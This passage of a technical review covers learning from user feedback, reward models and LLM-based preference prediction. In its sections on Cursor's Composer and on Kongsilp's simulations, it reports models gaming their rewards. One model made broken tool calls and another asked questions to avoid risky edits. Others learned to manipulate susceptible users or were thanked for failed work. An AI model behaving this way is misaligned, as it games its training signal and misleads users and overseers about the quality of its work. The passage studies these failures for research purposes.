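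The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative to the old model, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. For example, if the old model showed 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 25, the new one would show 79, and programmers would again accept about 25 but reject about 54 instead of 75.

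Fewer useless interruptions help people concentrate, but better selection of suggestions would achieve most of this, and the published figures don't show that the generator writes better code. Jain and colleagues mention that in 2022 GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a separate small model to hide suggestions that scored below 15%, probably because programmers were unlikely to accept them. This filtering doesn't change the generator.

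A rejection is also harder to interpret than an acceptance. In an open-source version of this training, described in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a suggestion counts as rejected if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, even if the suggestion is good and the programmer is still reading it.

### From suggestions to a coding agent

In March 2026 Cursor reported using a similar method for Composer, an agent that carries out larger programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a loop that turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. In a live test, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Cursor doesn't give error margins for these small gains.

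The way Cursor turned Composer's behaviour into rewards caused two problems. In one, Composer, which uses tools to read files and run commands, learned to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. A failed task could earn a negative reward, but a broken call never did, because Cursor discarded those examples. Cursor fixed this by counting them as negative examples.

The other problem was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so a risky edit could lower it, but asking the user a question couldn't. Composer began asking questions to put off risky edits, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward. It couldn't simply penalise questions, because they are often the right response to an ambiguous request.

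Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes such tricks more likely but also easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas users trying to get work done will complain. This argument is convincing for faults like code that doesn't run or an agent that won't edit, but less so for faults that users like or can't see. The users who tried OpenAI's sycophantic update didn't complain, and their approval helped persuade OpenAI to release it.

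### Polite thanks for failed work

Companies rarely know which approved outputs were good, so they can't easily measure the damage from mistaken approval. Researchers can measure it with simulated users. In 2024, Williams and colleagues trained models on simulated users' feedback, and the models learned to manipulate the users who were susceptible. This is a severe case of rewarding something other than quality, because the training encourages the model to change the person's judgement instead of improving the output. If only a few users are susceptible, the manipulation may be hard to detect from average satisfaction.

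Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied a different problem, people's politeness. A small language model worked on 30 tasks a day. Every night, further training made it more likely to repeat the attempts that a judge had accepted. Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulated deployments, lasting from six days to a year, with different judges.

Most of the experiments took place in a simulated online shop. When the judge had access to the true outcome, the model's average score on test purchases rose from 13 out of 100 to about 62 in a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, its score rose at first and then fell. In five runs of one year each, the self-judging model also received the user's comments. Its average score peaked at 52 around day 6 and was 5 at the end of the year.

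Kongsilp also tried scoring reactions with a separate model that read only the user's request and reaction, not the result. One version misjudged shoppers who gave up politely. For example, a shopper asked for loafers, and the shopping model bought nothing. The shopper left saying "thank you so much for trying to help me", and the scoring model gave this reaction the top score. In three of five runs, the shopping model was trained on one to three such failures on the first night. Its test score fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered.

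These shoppers knew they hadn't got what they wanted. They were thanking the model for its effort, and the reader mistook their thanks for approval of the result.

Kongsilp's next version first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict, and ignored it if it wasn't. On recorded reactions, the share of polite complaints and give-ups that it counted as successes fell from 15.8% to 1.0%. Four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 achieved with true outcomes. The fifth run fell to 0 after learning from a single failure on the first night that had drawn a polite reaction.

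The improvement didn't last. By day 60 the four successful runs had dropped to between 9 and 22, even though at most 10% of the examples they learned from were failures. Clear approval was rare, so the model learned from about two examples a day, compared with about 20 when the judge knew the outcomes. Kongsilp doesn't know whether the shortage caused the decline. A run with true outcomes but only two examples a day would help to show whether it did.

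Across 97 of the shopping runs, a higher share of failures among the accepted examples strongly predicted a lower score after two weeks (Spearman's ρ = −0.81, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking). Kongsilp points out that this is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures for the judge to accept. Leaving out the runs judged by true outcomes weakens the correlation to −0.61.

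The first night gives better evidence because every run started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a separate reader, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended between 0 and 3. Only one of the other thirteen ended below 28, and that run had never accepted any examples to learn from.

The shopping score mostly measures the simple skill of completing a purchase. The model did this in 19% of test tasks before training and 99% after two weeks of learning from true outcomes, but the products it bought matched the requests no better than before. A few good examples can teach a model to press "buy" more often, and a few bad ones can stop it, but the results might differ for a subtler skill.

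### When the user can't see the result

Kongsilp's other test was a simulated customer service desk, where the model changed bookings and orders in a database. The customers saw only the conversation, so if the model said it had cancelled a flight, they could not tell whether it had.

Here the reader understood the customers correctly. They were sincerely grateful, and they were often wrong. About 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures that the customers had thanked the model for. The table shows how the larger of two models, with 1.7 billion parameters, did on test tasks before training and after 30 days:

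| Type of task | Learning from true outcomes | Learning from customers' reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Airline (practised) | 28% → 35% | 25% → 2% |
| Retail (practised) | 11% → 6% | 11% → 3% |
| Telecom (never practised) | 32% → 10% | 33% → 8% |

The damage is clearest in the airline results. The other two types of task got worse even when the model learned only from real successes, so customers' mistaken thanks can't explain the whole decline. The training may have narrowed what the model could do, because about three-quarters of those successes were airline tasks. Each column averages only three runs, and Kongsilp didn't include any runs without training for comparison.

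To fix the airline problem, someone had to check the database or show it to the customers. A five-star scale or a better way of interpreting reactions would not have helped, because the customers would have given five stars to a cancellation that never happened.

Kongsilp suggests learning from what users do later, such as returning a purchase or cancelling a booking, when nobody can check the output straight away. Cursor's measure of whether the agent's edits stay in the codebase is one such signal. It gives the programmer time to discover a bug that wasn't visible when the edit first appeared. But the signal takes longer to arrive, and an edit can survive because nobody has looked at it again.

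## Do generative models predict preferences better than recommender-style scorers?

Meta, OpenAI and Cursor used people's reactions to change what their generators write. Recommenders use the same kind of reaction to predict what a person will like next. A language model can be given the same task, with the person's history and a description of a new item as input and a rating or a yes or no as output.

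"Predicting preferences" can mean two tasks. One is to predict what a particular reader will like from that reader's history, for which language models are an alternative to collaborative filtering. The other is to pick the output that people in general prefer, without using anyone's history. The candidates for this second task are a generator's own probabilities, a preference model that returns a score, and a generative judge that writes out its verdict.

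### Five old ratings and a new film

Ryu and Yanaka (2025), in *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews*, gave eight language models five items that a person had rated and asked how the person would rate a sixth. In one version, the models also read the person's reviews of the five items. None of the models had been further trained on ratings. Kang and colleagues had reported in 2023 that language models with such training could match traditional recommenders.

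For comparison, Ryu and Yanaka used the average of the person's five ratings, and matrix factorisation trained on the five ratings of everyone in the test. The table gives the results for o3, an OpenAI model. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the predictions put all the ratings in the right order. The error is roughly how far a prediction typically was from the true rating. Film ratings were between 1 and 10.

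| Method | Films: rank correlation | Films: error | Books: rank correlation | Books: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, past ratings only | 0.341 | 2.35 | 0.280 | 1.36 |
| o3, past ratings and reviews | 0.488 | 2.05 | 0.331 | 1.20 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.557 | 2.09 | 0.234 | 1.81 |
| Person's own average | 0.231 | 2.24 | 0.353 | 1.13 |

On films, matrix factorisation ordered the ratings best, but o3 with reviews made slightly smaller errors. On books, the person's own average rating beat both. Most book ratings are near the top of the scale, so a high guess is usually close. On recipes, the average also beat every language model on both measures.

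Matrix factorisation needs other people to have rated the same items. The book data had 1,000 sets of five ratings spread over an enormous catalogue, so other people had probably rated few of the target books. A large bookshop would have far more ratings of its popular titles.

The reviews helped a lot, improving the rank correlation for all eight models on all three datasets. When Ryu and Yanaka swapped in other people's reviews, the two models they tested got worse, so those models had been using what the reviews said. Our reader with twenty marked poems has written no reviews, so the first row of the table is the closer match, although twenty marks are more than five.

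### What the text adds

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs in Recommendation Tasks*, tested yes-no predictions directly. Their models had to predict whether someone would choose an item, using data on news, videos, books, music and fashion. The measure is AUC, the chance that a model scores a random yes above a random no, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The table shows the best model of each kind, averaged over the five datasets:

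| Model | What it knew about each item | AUC | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional recommender | An ID number | 0.683 | 0.7 ms |
| Conventional recommender | Its title or description | 0.692 | 1.2 ms |
| Conventional recommender | A language model's numerical summary of the text | 0.717 | 1.3 ms |
| Language model, trained on choices | An ID number | 0.658 | 6.4 s |
| Language model, trained on choices | Its title or description | 0.758 | 7.7 s |
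| Language model, no such training | Its title or description | 0.623 | 9.7 s |

The best language model beat every conventional recommender, but only after training on people's choices. Without that training, most of the language models did about as well as guessing. A language model given ID numbers instead of titles did worse than a conventional recommender given the same numbers, so the advantage came from reading the text.

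The best language model led the best conventional recommender by 0.08 on books and music, about 0.02 on news and videos, and 0.01 on fashion. Pretraining data probably includes writing about many of the books and albums, but is less likely to include any about a shirt in a clothing catalogue. The fashion and video data also contained no recorded noes, so Liu and colleagues instead used random items that the person hadn't chosen.

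The experiments used training data cut to about 100,000 examples per dataset. Conventional recommenders at large services learn from far more, and the extra data should help them most because they rely entirely on other people's histories. On the other hand, the language models tested are much weaker than today's.

Speed is a bigger obstacle. Scoring 500 candidates at 7.7 seconds each would take 64 minutes on the same processor. The conventional recommender that used a language model's summaries would take less than a second. Liu and colleagues calculate that this recommender keeps 95% of the slower system's accuracy. Because guessing already scores 0.5, it's fairer to say that it keeps 84% of the improvement over guessing. That is still a good trade for a system 5,800 times faster.

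Text doesn't show which items people tend to choose together, a weakness when a model must choose from a whole catalogue. *Do LLMs Benefit from User and Item Embeddings in Recommendation Tasks?* (2026) compared language models with SimpleX, a collaborative filter. On a dataset of beauty products, SimpleX included the right item in its ten suggestions for 4.7% of people, compared with 0.65% for the better of two Llama recommenders that used only text. Both Llama recommenders also did worse than SimpleX on music and films. But a language model given the numbers that collaborative filtering had learned for people and items beat the traditional recommenders on two of the three datasets.

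*RRCM* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In its tests, language models beat SASRec, a conventional recommender that predicts the next item from the order of past ones. The two strongest existing language-model systems were one that looked up facts about the items and one that received signals from other users' behaviour.

*LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) argues that one person's data and data from millions of people complement each other, because some patterns appear only across many people. Collaborative filtering might find that viewers who finish a certain thriller also like an unrelated cookery programme, a link that neither description would suggest. But only a model that reads the text can score a newly generated poem, which nobody has rated yet.

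### Reading or remembering?

A language model can outperform another recommender without relying much on its world knowledge. In *On the Memorization Behavior of LLMs in Generative Recommendation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to generate the code of the next item a person would buy. They compared it with TIGER, a generative recommender that doesn't start from a pretrained language model.

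One test measured how often each system recommended an item that another customer had bought directly after one of the person's own items, such as football socks after boots. The language model did this more often than TIGER. In five of six comparisons, its lead over TIGER was larger among people whose next purchase could be predicted from such a pair. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from memorizing which items people buy after others, which doesn't require any information about what the items are.

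Kim and colleagues also trained the model to name items that people bought at around the same time and items with similar descriptions. This raised the share of people whose next purchase was among its top five suggestions by an average of 21%. For sporting goods, the gain was 50% among people whose next purchase simple memory couldn't help predict and 17% among the rest.

Language models may also have memorised the test data. Researchers often use MovieLens-1M, a public collection of a million film ratings. *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (2026) cites memorisation rates for this dataset of 12.9% in Llama 3.1 405B and 80.76% in GPT-4. *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (2026) cites earlier findings that models that had memorised more of the dataset also gave better recommendations.

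*Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025) found far less memorisation. Given all but the last film in a person's history, three open models named the last one at most 0.22% of the time. The studies tested different models, and a model may have memorised which films are in the dataset without memorising who watched them.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Leakage Trap*, measured the effects of such exposure by deliberately training a language model on a tenth of a benchmark, including test examples, mixed with six times as much unrelated data. They then built the same seven recommenders on this contaminated model and on a clean copy. Contamination changed the AUC by between −12.5% and +7%. On a dataset of books, it also reversed the order of two systems. BinLLM fell from 0.821 on the clean model to 0.746 on the contaminated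 one, while PersonPrompt rose from 0.721 to 0.771.

A language model's pretraining data may include the answers to a public test, which can't happen with a collaborative filter because it has no pretraining. Small leads on public data are therefore weak evidence that a language model understands people's tastes. Having the answers in the pretraining data could have contributed to the leads on books and music in Liu and colleagues' tests, though nobody has shown that it did.

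### Removing the averages

Much of a rating reflects how strictly the person rates and how good the item generally is, rather than individual taste. Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Preferences in Personalized Recommendation?*, found that a person's or an item's average rating predicted new ratings about as accurately as existing language-model methods.

PerRecBench is a test in which neither a product's average rating nor a person's helps. It groups people who bought the same product at around the same time and subtracts each person's average rating from their rating of the product. The language model is given everyone's history and has to rank the people by how much they liked the product relative to their own average. Since everyone in a group rated the same product, and the subtraction removes most of the difference between strict and lenient customers,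 the remaining differences are close to individual taste.

Tan and colleagues scored the rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The 19 language models' average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.18. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, therefore put about 59 pairs in 100 in the right order, when guessing would get 50. Most models did better when they compared people directly than when they predicted each person's rating separately.

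These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. We also can't tell from the scores whether a collaborative filter could beat 59%. But they suggest that a language model can have a respectable rating error while capturing little of what makes one customer different from another.

### A generator's probabilities against a trained score

If the aim is to find what people in general prefer, a generator can rank texts without a scoring layer, because it already gives each text a probability. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a study from Anthropic, tested how well this works. The result is now historical, but it is still one of the clearest comparisons of the two approaches.

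The researchers trained one copy of a language model to imitate good examples and ranked texts by the average log-probability it gave their tokens. They trained another copy as a preference model on pairs of good and bad examples and ranked texts by its score. The models had between 13 million and 52 billion parameters.

For the programming test, they collected about 500,000 Python functions that came with automatic tests. Language models wrote new versions of each function, and the tests sorted these into correct and incorrect. Both kinds of ranking model learned from the results. A generator then wrote 100 attempts at each new function, and the researchers checked how often each model's top choice was correct. They ran similar comparisons on other tasks:

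| Task | Type of judgement | Which ranked better? |
|---|---|---|
| Python functions | Right or wrong | About equal |
| Supplying the last word of a passage (Lambada) | Right or wrong | About equal |
| Four tests of moral judgement | Right or wrong | About equal |
| Summaries of short articles | Better or worse | Preference model, by far |
| Most sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | Better or worse | Preference model, by far |
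| Which of two situations is more pleasant | Better or worse | Preference model |

A model can learn by imitating correct answers if they are all equally good, but imitation is harder when some are better than others. Developers must either use only the best examples, which are few, or include many decent ones, in which case the model learns to assign those high probability too. A preference model can learn from both the best and the decent examples, because it is trained on pairs of summaries in which the better one is marked.

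The tie on programming may depend on the amount of data. Askell and colleagues note that their code models had already been trained on a great deal of Python, which made imitation unusually strong. In a study of mathematics problems from the same year, with only thousands of training problems, a trained checker improved faster with more data than imitation did. In the programming test, some preference models also became less reliable as they chose from more attempts.

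Despite these results, preference models may be useful for yes-no labels. Approved poems still differ in quality, so they are more like the summaries than like programs that pass a test.

### Coarse labels as preparation

Askell and colleagues also found a case where coarser labels worked better. They wanted preference models to need fewer human judgements, so they first trained the models on public data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. On the Reddit and Stack Exchange data, the models learned which of two posts was better. They then trained the models further on a small dataset for a different task, such as judging summaries.

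They tried the public data in two forms. In the ranked form, the model had to score the better post, A, above the worse one, B. In the binarised form, it learned to classify each post on its own as good or bad. It had to score A with the label "good" above A with the label "bad", and the reverse for B.

With 500 pairs from the new task, the binarised form gave an average accuracy about 5 points higher than the ranked form, and with 5,000 pairs the difference was 2 points. This is probably because a model that has learned exactly which Reddit comments are more popular may have to unlearn much of that order before it can rank summaries, while a model that has learned only a rough division into good and bad has less to unlearn. An experiment with artificial data appeared to confirm this.

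This is encouraging for anyone with many coarse labels from one place and a few good ones from another. But as in the KTO experiments, the labels came from splitting comparisons. The gain also gradually disappears as data from the new task accumulates.

### Judges that write first

The preference models in that study returned only a number. A generative judge can first write down what is wrong with an answer, and more recent work suggests that this helps. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA, who trained judges on yes-no questions drawn from people's comments, got their best results from one that reasoned in words before answering. It scored 86.2 on RM-Bench and 81.4 on JudgeBench, about 3 and 5 points more than the version that returned only a number. The gain was larger on JudgeBench, where the better response is the objectively correct one. A judge can check a calculation by working through it,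 but it is less clear how reasoning would help it decide whether a poem is funny.

Results on personal taste are mixed. Ryu and Yanaka had their eight language models write a predicted version of the person's review before predicting the rating. Compared with predicting the rating directly, this raised the rank correlation in 15 of 24 cases and lowered it in nine. It tended to help smaller models more. Llama 3.1 8B's correlation rose from 0.186 to 0.276 on books, while GPT-4.1's fell from 0.443 to 0.390 on films.

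The text a model writes before predicting a rating can change the prediction, as it did for a Dracula film that a critic had given 1 out of 10. The language model Gemma 3 12B predicted a 7 when it answered directly, but a 3 after writing an imaginary review that began by calling the film "a load of hooey". When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, the model listed the critic's likes and dislikes, wrote a kinder review and predicted an 8.

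### Good writers that rank badly

A model that produces a certain kind of text doesn't necessarily rank that kind highest. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023), Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues trained a language model only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens, so it learned to write long sentences. When they used its probabilities to choose between a short sentence and a long one, the short one had, on average, a 97% chance of being chosen.

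This is because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Each is at most 1, so every extra token tends to lower the product. When Dumoulin and colleagues adjusted for length, the short sentence's chance of winning fell to 5%, though the model would have written the same sentences with or without the adjustment.

Training a generative model on people's comparisons doesn't reliably make it rank responses the way people do. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that most of the leading preference-trained models they tested gave the response people preferred a higher probability than the rejected one in fewer than 60% of pairs.

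This is partly because DPO's loss does not depend on which response was more likely under the reference model. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected response more likely by 20 nats, which is quite possible for texts of several hundred tokens. With β = 0.1, by the time training has closed this gap, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.13 and the weight on the pair's gradient is down to a quarter of its initial value. If training stops a little earlier, the model still ranks the pair wrongly. Chen and colleagues conclude that DPO is badly suited to correcting even mild ranking errors in the reference model.

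The generator may have improved all the same. People see only what it writes, and it may never write either of those two responses.

We can avoid the starting-point problem by using the generator's implicit reward, which is the change in a response's log-probability from the reference model's. But this often predicts preferences less accurately than a preference model does. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin and colleagues compared implicit rewards with scores from a separate layer, using the same language models, data and loss. The implicit rewards generalised worse, especially when the wording changed, because they depended more on particular tokens.

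Razin and colleagues also tested whether implicit rewards do badly because the model would have to learn to produce good answers to recognise them. Their evidence is against this explanation. When the task was to find a route that visits every point once, the model learned to recognise correct routes without being able to produce one.

### A preference model as a hidden generator

In theory, a preference model already contains a generator. Dumoulin and colleagues suppose that a reader has an implicit preference distribution, which gives every possible poem a probability p. Asked to choose between two poems, the reader picks A with probability

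P(A beats B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

This is the Luce choice rule, which is the Bradley-Terry formula with the quality u equal to the logarithm of p. If the reader picks A over B 77% of the time, as in the first section, A is 3.3 times as probable as B in this distribution.

Fitting scores to enough comparisons therefore recovers the whole distribution, apart from a constant. Statisticians call this density estimation. A generator that wrote each poem with probability proportional to exp(score) would reproduce the reader's distribution exactly, without needing a separate stage of reinforcement learning.

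The proof assumes that any two outputs might be compared and that there is enough data to learn from. In Dumoulin and colleagues' demonstration, the outputs were numbers between −10 and 10, and about 33,000 random pairs covered the range well. No set of comparisons could cover all possible poems that well, so the scores of unfamiliar poems are extrapolations. The tunes with repeated notes that Gwern's generator found were also unfamiliar, and their scores were extrapolations too.

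The distribution may also not be what the reader wants. Someone who picks a limerick over a sonnet three times out of four doesn't necessarily want a quarter of the poems to be sonnets. Dumoulin and colleagues acknowledge that people may not follow the Luce rule, and that the resulting distribution may not be a good guide to what a model should write.

DPO would not reproduce the distribution in any case if the reader follows the Luce rule. It leads to

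p_trained(y) ∝ p_reference(y) × p(y)^(1/β)

With β = 0.1, DPO raises the preference to the tenth power, so if the reader finds one poem 3.3 times as probable as another, DPO multiplies its relative odds by about 160,000. If the reader's choices instead express only how much each poem improves on what the reference model would normally write, DPO recovers p. The same comparisons fit both assumptions, so we can't tell from the data which one is right.

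### Iced coffee and hot coffee

The view also shows what goes wrong when people's preferences differ. Dumoulin and colleagues imagine one person who likes iced coffee and another who likes it hot. A system serves them coffees at different temperatures and records which coffee wins each comparison, but not who chose it.

Suppose both people rank lukewarm coffee second. They then disagree about every pair, so each temperature wins half its comparisons against each of the others. All three get the same score, and a generator that followed the scores would serve lukewarm coffee a third of the time, although it is nobody's favourite. In Dumoulin and colleagues' simulation, the trained model also learned to serve lukewarm coffee.

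The same effect appeared in a language model. One simulated judge liked short sentences and the other liked long ones. After training on their pooled choices, the model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than a model trained on either judge's choices alone. When a single simulated judge liked both short and long sentences, the model learned to write both. Real people disagree less neatly, but developers often pool many people's choices, as these simulations did.

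As with the ten readers and two poems earlier, yes-no judgements would help only if people dislike the compromise enough to say no to it. If both say yes to lukewarm coffee, it would win.

Recording who made each choice is more dependable. Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two coffee drinkers' preferences without names, but the same method failed with sentences. Matrix factorisation doesn't have this problem because every mark in its table belongs to a particular person. Developers can give a language model the same information by putting each person's history in its prompt, if the history shows enough about what the person likes.

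## What tests would separate the ability to judge from the ability to produce?

Developers usually test a preference model by withholding some judgements from training and counting how many of them it predicts correctly. This held-out accuracy can be misleadingly high. Our reader said no to thirteen of the twenty poems, so a model that always predicts no would be right 65% of the time. Asking which of two poems the reader prefers removes that shortcut, but if most pairs contain a good poem and a broken one, a model can do well without learning much about taste.

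A more serious problem is that the hidden judgements cover the same kinds of output as the training judgements, while a generator in training soon produces different kinds. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on pairs of responses from a public dataset. It ordered 76% of other pairs from that dataset correctly, but only 59% of pairs from the generator it was supposed to train. A reward model trained only on that generator's outputs ordered 66% of the generator's pairs correctly and 63% of the dataset's.

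In the RLHF Book's lecture on preference data, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". Several studies have measured how good a proxy it is by training generators and checking the results.

### Does accuracy predict the trained generator?

The benchmark *RewardBench* (2024) scores reward models on how often they prefer the better of two responses. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether such scores predict what people think of a generator trained using the reward model. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Each of nine reward models selected its top-ranked response to each prompt, and the researchers used DPO to train a separate copy of the Llama model to prefer that response to one of the others. Users of Chatbot Arena then compared the resulting generators blind, casting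 12,190 votes.

The reward models' accuracy on earlier Chatbot Arena votes correlated at about 0.77 with how well their generators did. A reward model's accuracy on its weakest kinds of request predicted the outcome slightly better than its average accuracy did, perhaps because a generator can exploit any weak spot. Scores on *RewardBench* correlated negatively with the outcome. With only nine generators, the true value of the 0.77 correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also tried many measures, so the best one probably benefited from luck.

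Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, made the task harder by asking reward models to find the one correct response among four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the results of best-of-16 selection on standard tests. They also trained a generator by reinforcement learning with 17 of the reward models. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but all the decent reward models did about equally well. However, reward models built from a different starting model than the generator often gave no improvement, even with top scores.

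Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, used 13 reward models to train each of four generators and found much weaker correlations. The table puts the results together:

| Study | Reward models | How they changed the output | What measured the gain | Correlation between accuracy and gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | People's votes | 0.77 |
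| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 selection | Standard tests | 0.87 |
| Razin and colleagues | 6 | Reinforcement learning | Another reward model | −0.28 on the generator's outputs, −0.51 on ready-made ones |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Reinforcement learning | Another reward model | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

Accuracy seems to predict success when a reward model only has to pick among a generator's ordinary outputs, as in the first two rows. It predicts much less in reinforcement learning, where the outputs keep changing and the size of each score matters. The negative values in the third row exaggerate the problem, because one of the six reward models was artificial and ranked everything correctly but gave almost identical scores.

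Researchers have proposed other benchmarks to close the gap. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tests six kinds of preference separately, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests individual users' criteria. Both report strong links with the quality of the final outputs, but these are the benchmark makers' own results.

### Why the spread of scores matters

Reinforcement learning raises or lowers an output's probability in proportion to how far its score is above or below the generator's current average. A reward model that gives all outputs nearly the same score therefore trains the generator slowly, even if it ranks them correctly.

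Razin and colleagues measure the spread of scores by their variance, which equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two random outputs for the same request. They prove that the minimum training time for a given improvement is proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer. In their experiment, they first put all the reward models on the same scale so that none could have a larger variance just from using bigger numbers. Variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the true improvement after one pass through the data, and the average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94.

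A wide spread of scores doesn't help if the scores are wrong. Another experiment compared four public reward models. Generators trained with the highest-variance model gained the most on that model's own score, but the model was inaccurate and didn't produce the best generators.

Some scoring errors even speed up training. In a simulation by Shang and colleagues, the correct reward was 1 for the best output, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for all the others. When the generator initially wrote the mediocre output far more often than the best one, training concentrated on the mediocre output and stayed there for a long time. Wrongly scoring the mediocre output −1 let training move directly to the best one.

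They found something similar when they trained a real language model to follow two instructions at once. Giving half credit for following one instruction sometimes taught the model only the easier one, while a yes-no reward for following both taught it both. In other cases, half credit worked and the yes-no reward failed. So if a generator already writes some excellent poems, a reader who says no to passable ones might teach it more than a reader who grades them accurately.

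### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Training a generator with two judges of nearly the same accuracy can also produce very different results. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same generator with each of two generative judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. The scores that both judges gave the generator rose steadily, but its performance on standard tests improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

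On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with unsound reasons, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. For example, when someone's presentation has gone badly, a judge might rightly prefer a comforting reply but give its bullet points as the reason. A generator trained by such a judge might learn to add bullet points to every reply.

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and also classified the judges' reasons as sound or unsound. Its own rate of unsound reasons was the lowest, at 5.6%, so the measure may partly reflect how much a judge resembles Gemini.

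### Measuring what the generator writes

Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue in *Preference learning made easy* that win rate is the only way to evaluate a generator from comparison data alone. Win rate is the average probability that people prefer the generator's output to a competitor's, such as the reference model's.

Their argument starts from two conditions. If two systems each write only one response, the first system's score must rise with the probability that people prefer its response. When systems write many responses, each request and response must count in proportion to how often it occurs. They prove that only a win rate meets both conditions, although one may first apply any increasing function to the preference probabilities.

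Held-out accuracy fails the second condition because the test pairs may consist of texts that the generator never writes. A generator could give the better poem in every test pair the higher probability and still answer every request with a bad poem that isn't in the test.

The proof covers comparisons, and a win rate doesn't show whether people want either output. The natural equivalent of a win rate for yes-no judgements is the share of the generator's own outputs that people approve. Measuring both win rates and approval rates would be sensible, since approval rates reveal little about differences among very good outputs.

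A generator can fail because its optimisation failed, even when the scorer is perfect, so a low win rate doesn't necessarily mean that the labels were poor. When Zhang and Ranganath trained a language model by reinforcement learning, it did much worse than their theory predicted, and replacing the learned reward model with the judge that measured the win rates didn't help. Across their reinforcement-learning runs, the final training loss predicted the win rate better than the choice of objective or the strength of the KL penalty did.

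### Five tests

Suppose we have a scorer trained on yes-no labels. One hypothesis is that it only recognises approved outputs among familiar ones. The other is that it has learned enough about quality to help a generator write better outputs. The predictions below are inferences from the results in earlier sections:

| Test | If it only recognises familiar outputs | If it can guide a generator |
|---|---|---|
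| Rank outputs that all earned a yes | Agrees with people's comparisons about half the time | Agrees clearly more than half the time |
| Measure true quality as best-of-n selection uses a larger n | Quality levels off or falls while the score rises | Quality keeps rising with the score |
| Measure accuracy on outputs made to raise the score | Accuracy falls towards 50% | Accuracy stays close to its usual level |
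| Use the same labels with a strong and a weak reference model | Only the strong one improves | Both improve, and the weak one learns to write good outputs that used to be rare |
| Judge and write in a style missing from the labelled outputs | Scores in the new style are close to guesses | Scores match people's opinions, and people approve the new outputs |

The first test needs pairs of approved poems where readers reliably prefer one, because if readers are indifferent, a scorer shouldn't rate one much higher either. The "Ties" questions in *RewardBench 2* check for this with tasks such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be bigger than the gaps among the right ones.

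For the second test, Frick and colleagues plotted how often reward models chose a correct answer from up to 32 responses. On a set of programming problems, many reward models chose correctly less often as the number of responses grew. Because this test measured correctness, a version for taste would need people to judge the chosen responses.

The third test checks for the failure behind Gwern's repetitive tunes. Researchers would train a generator against the scorer, save its outputs at several stages and ask people to compare pairs from each stage. Measuring the scorer's accuracy only on outputs from before this training, as in the 59% result, isn't enough.

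A failure on the fourth test is weaker evidence, because even perfect labels can't reinforce an output that the generator never produces. Razin and colleagues tested the same public reward models on several generators and found that the best reward model depended on the generator, partly because the spread of scores also differed between generators.

The fifth test could leave every haiku out of the labelled poems, then have the scorer judge haiku and the generator write them. A language model will already have learned about haiku in pretraining, so researchers should repeat the test with a scorer trained on shuffled labels. Only the difference between the two results would come from the reader's answers.

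### A proposed experiment

None of these tests shows whether yes-no answers are a better use of people's time than comparisons or written reasons. The following experiment, this reference's own proposal, would compare all three.

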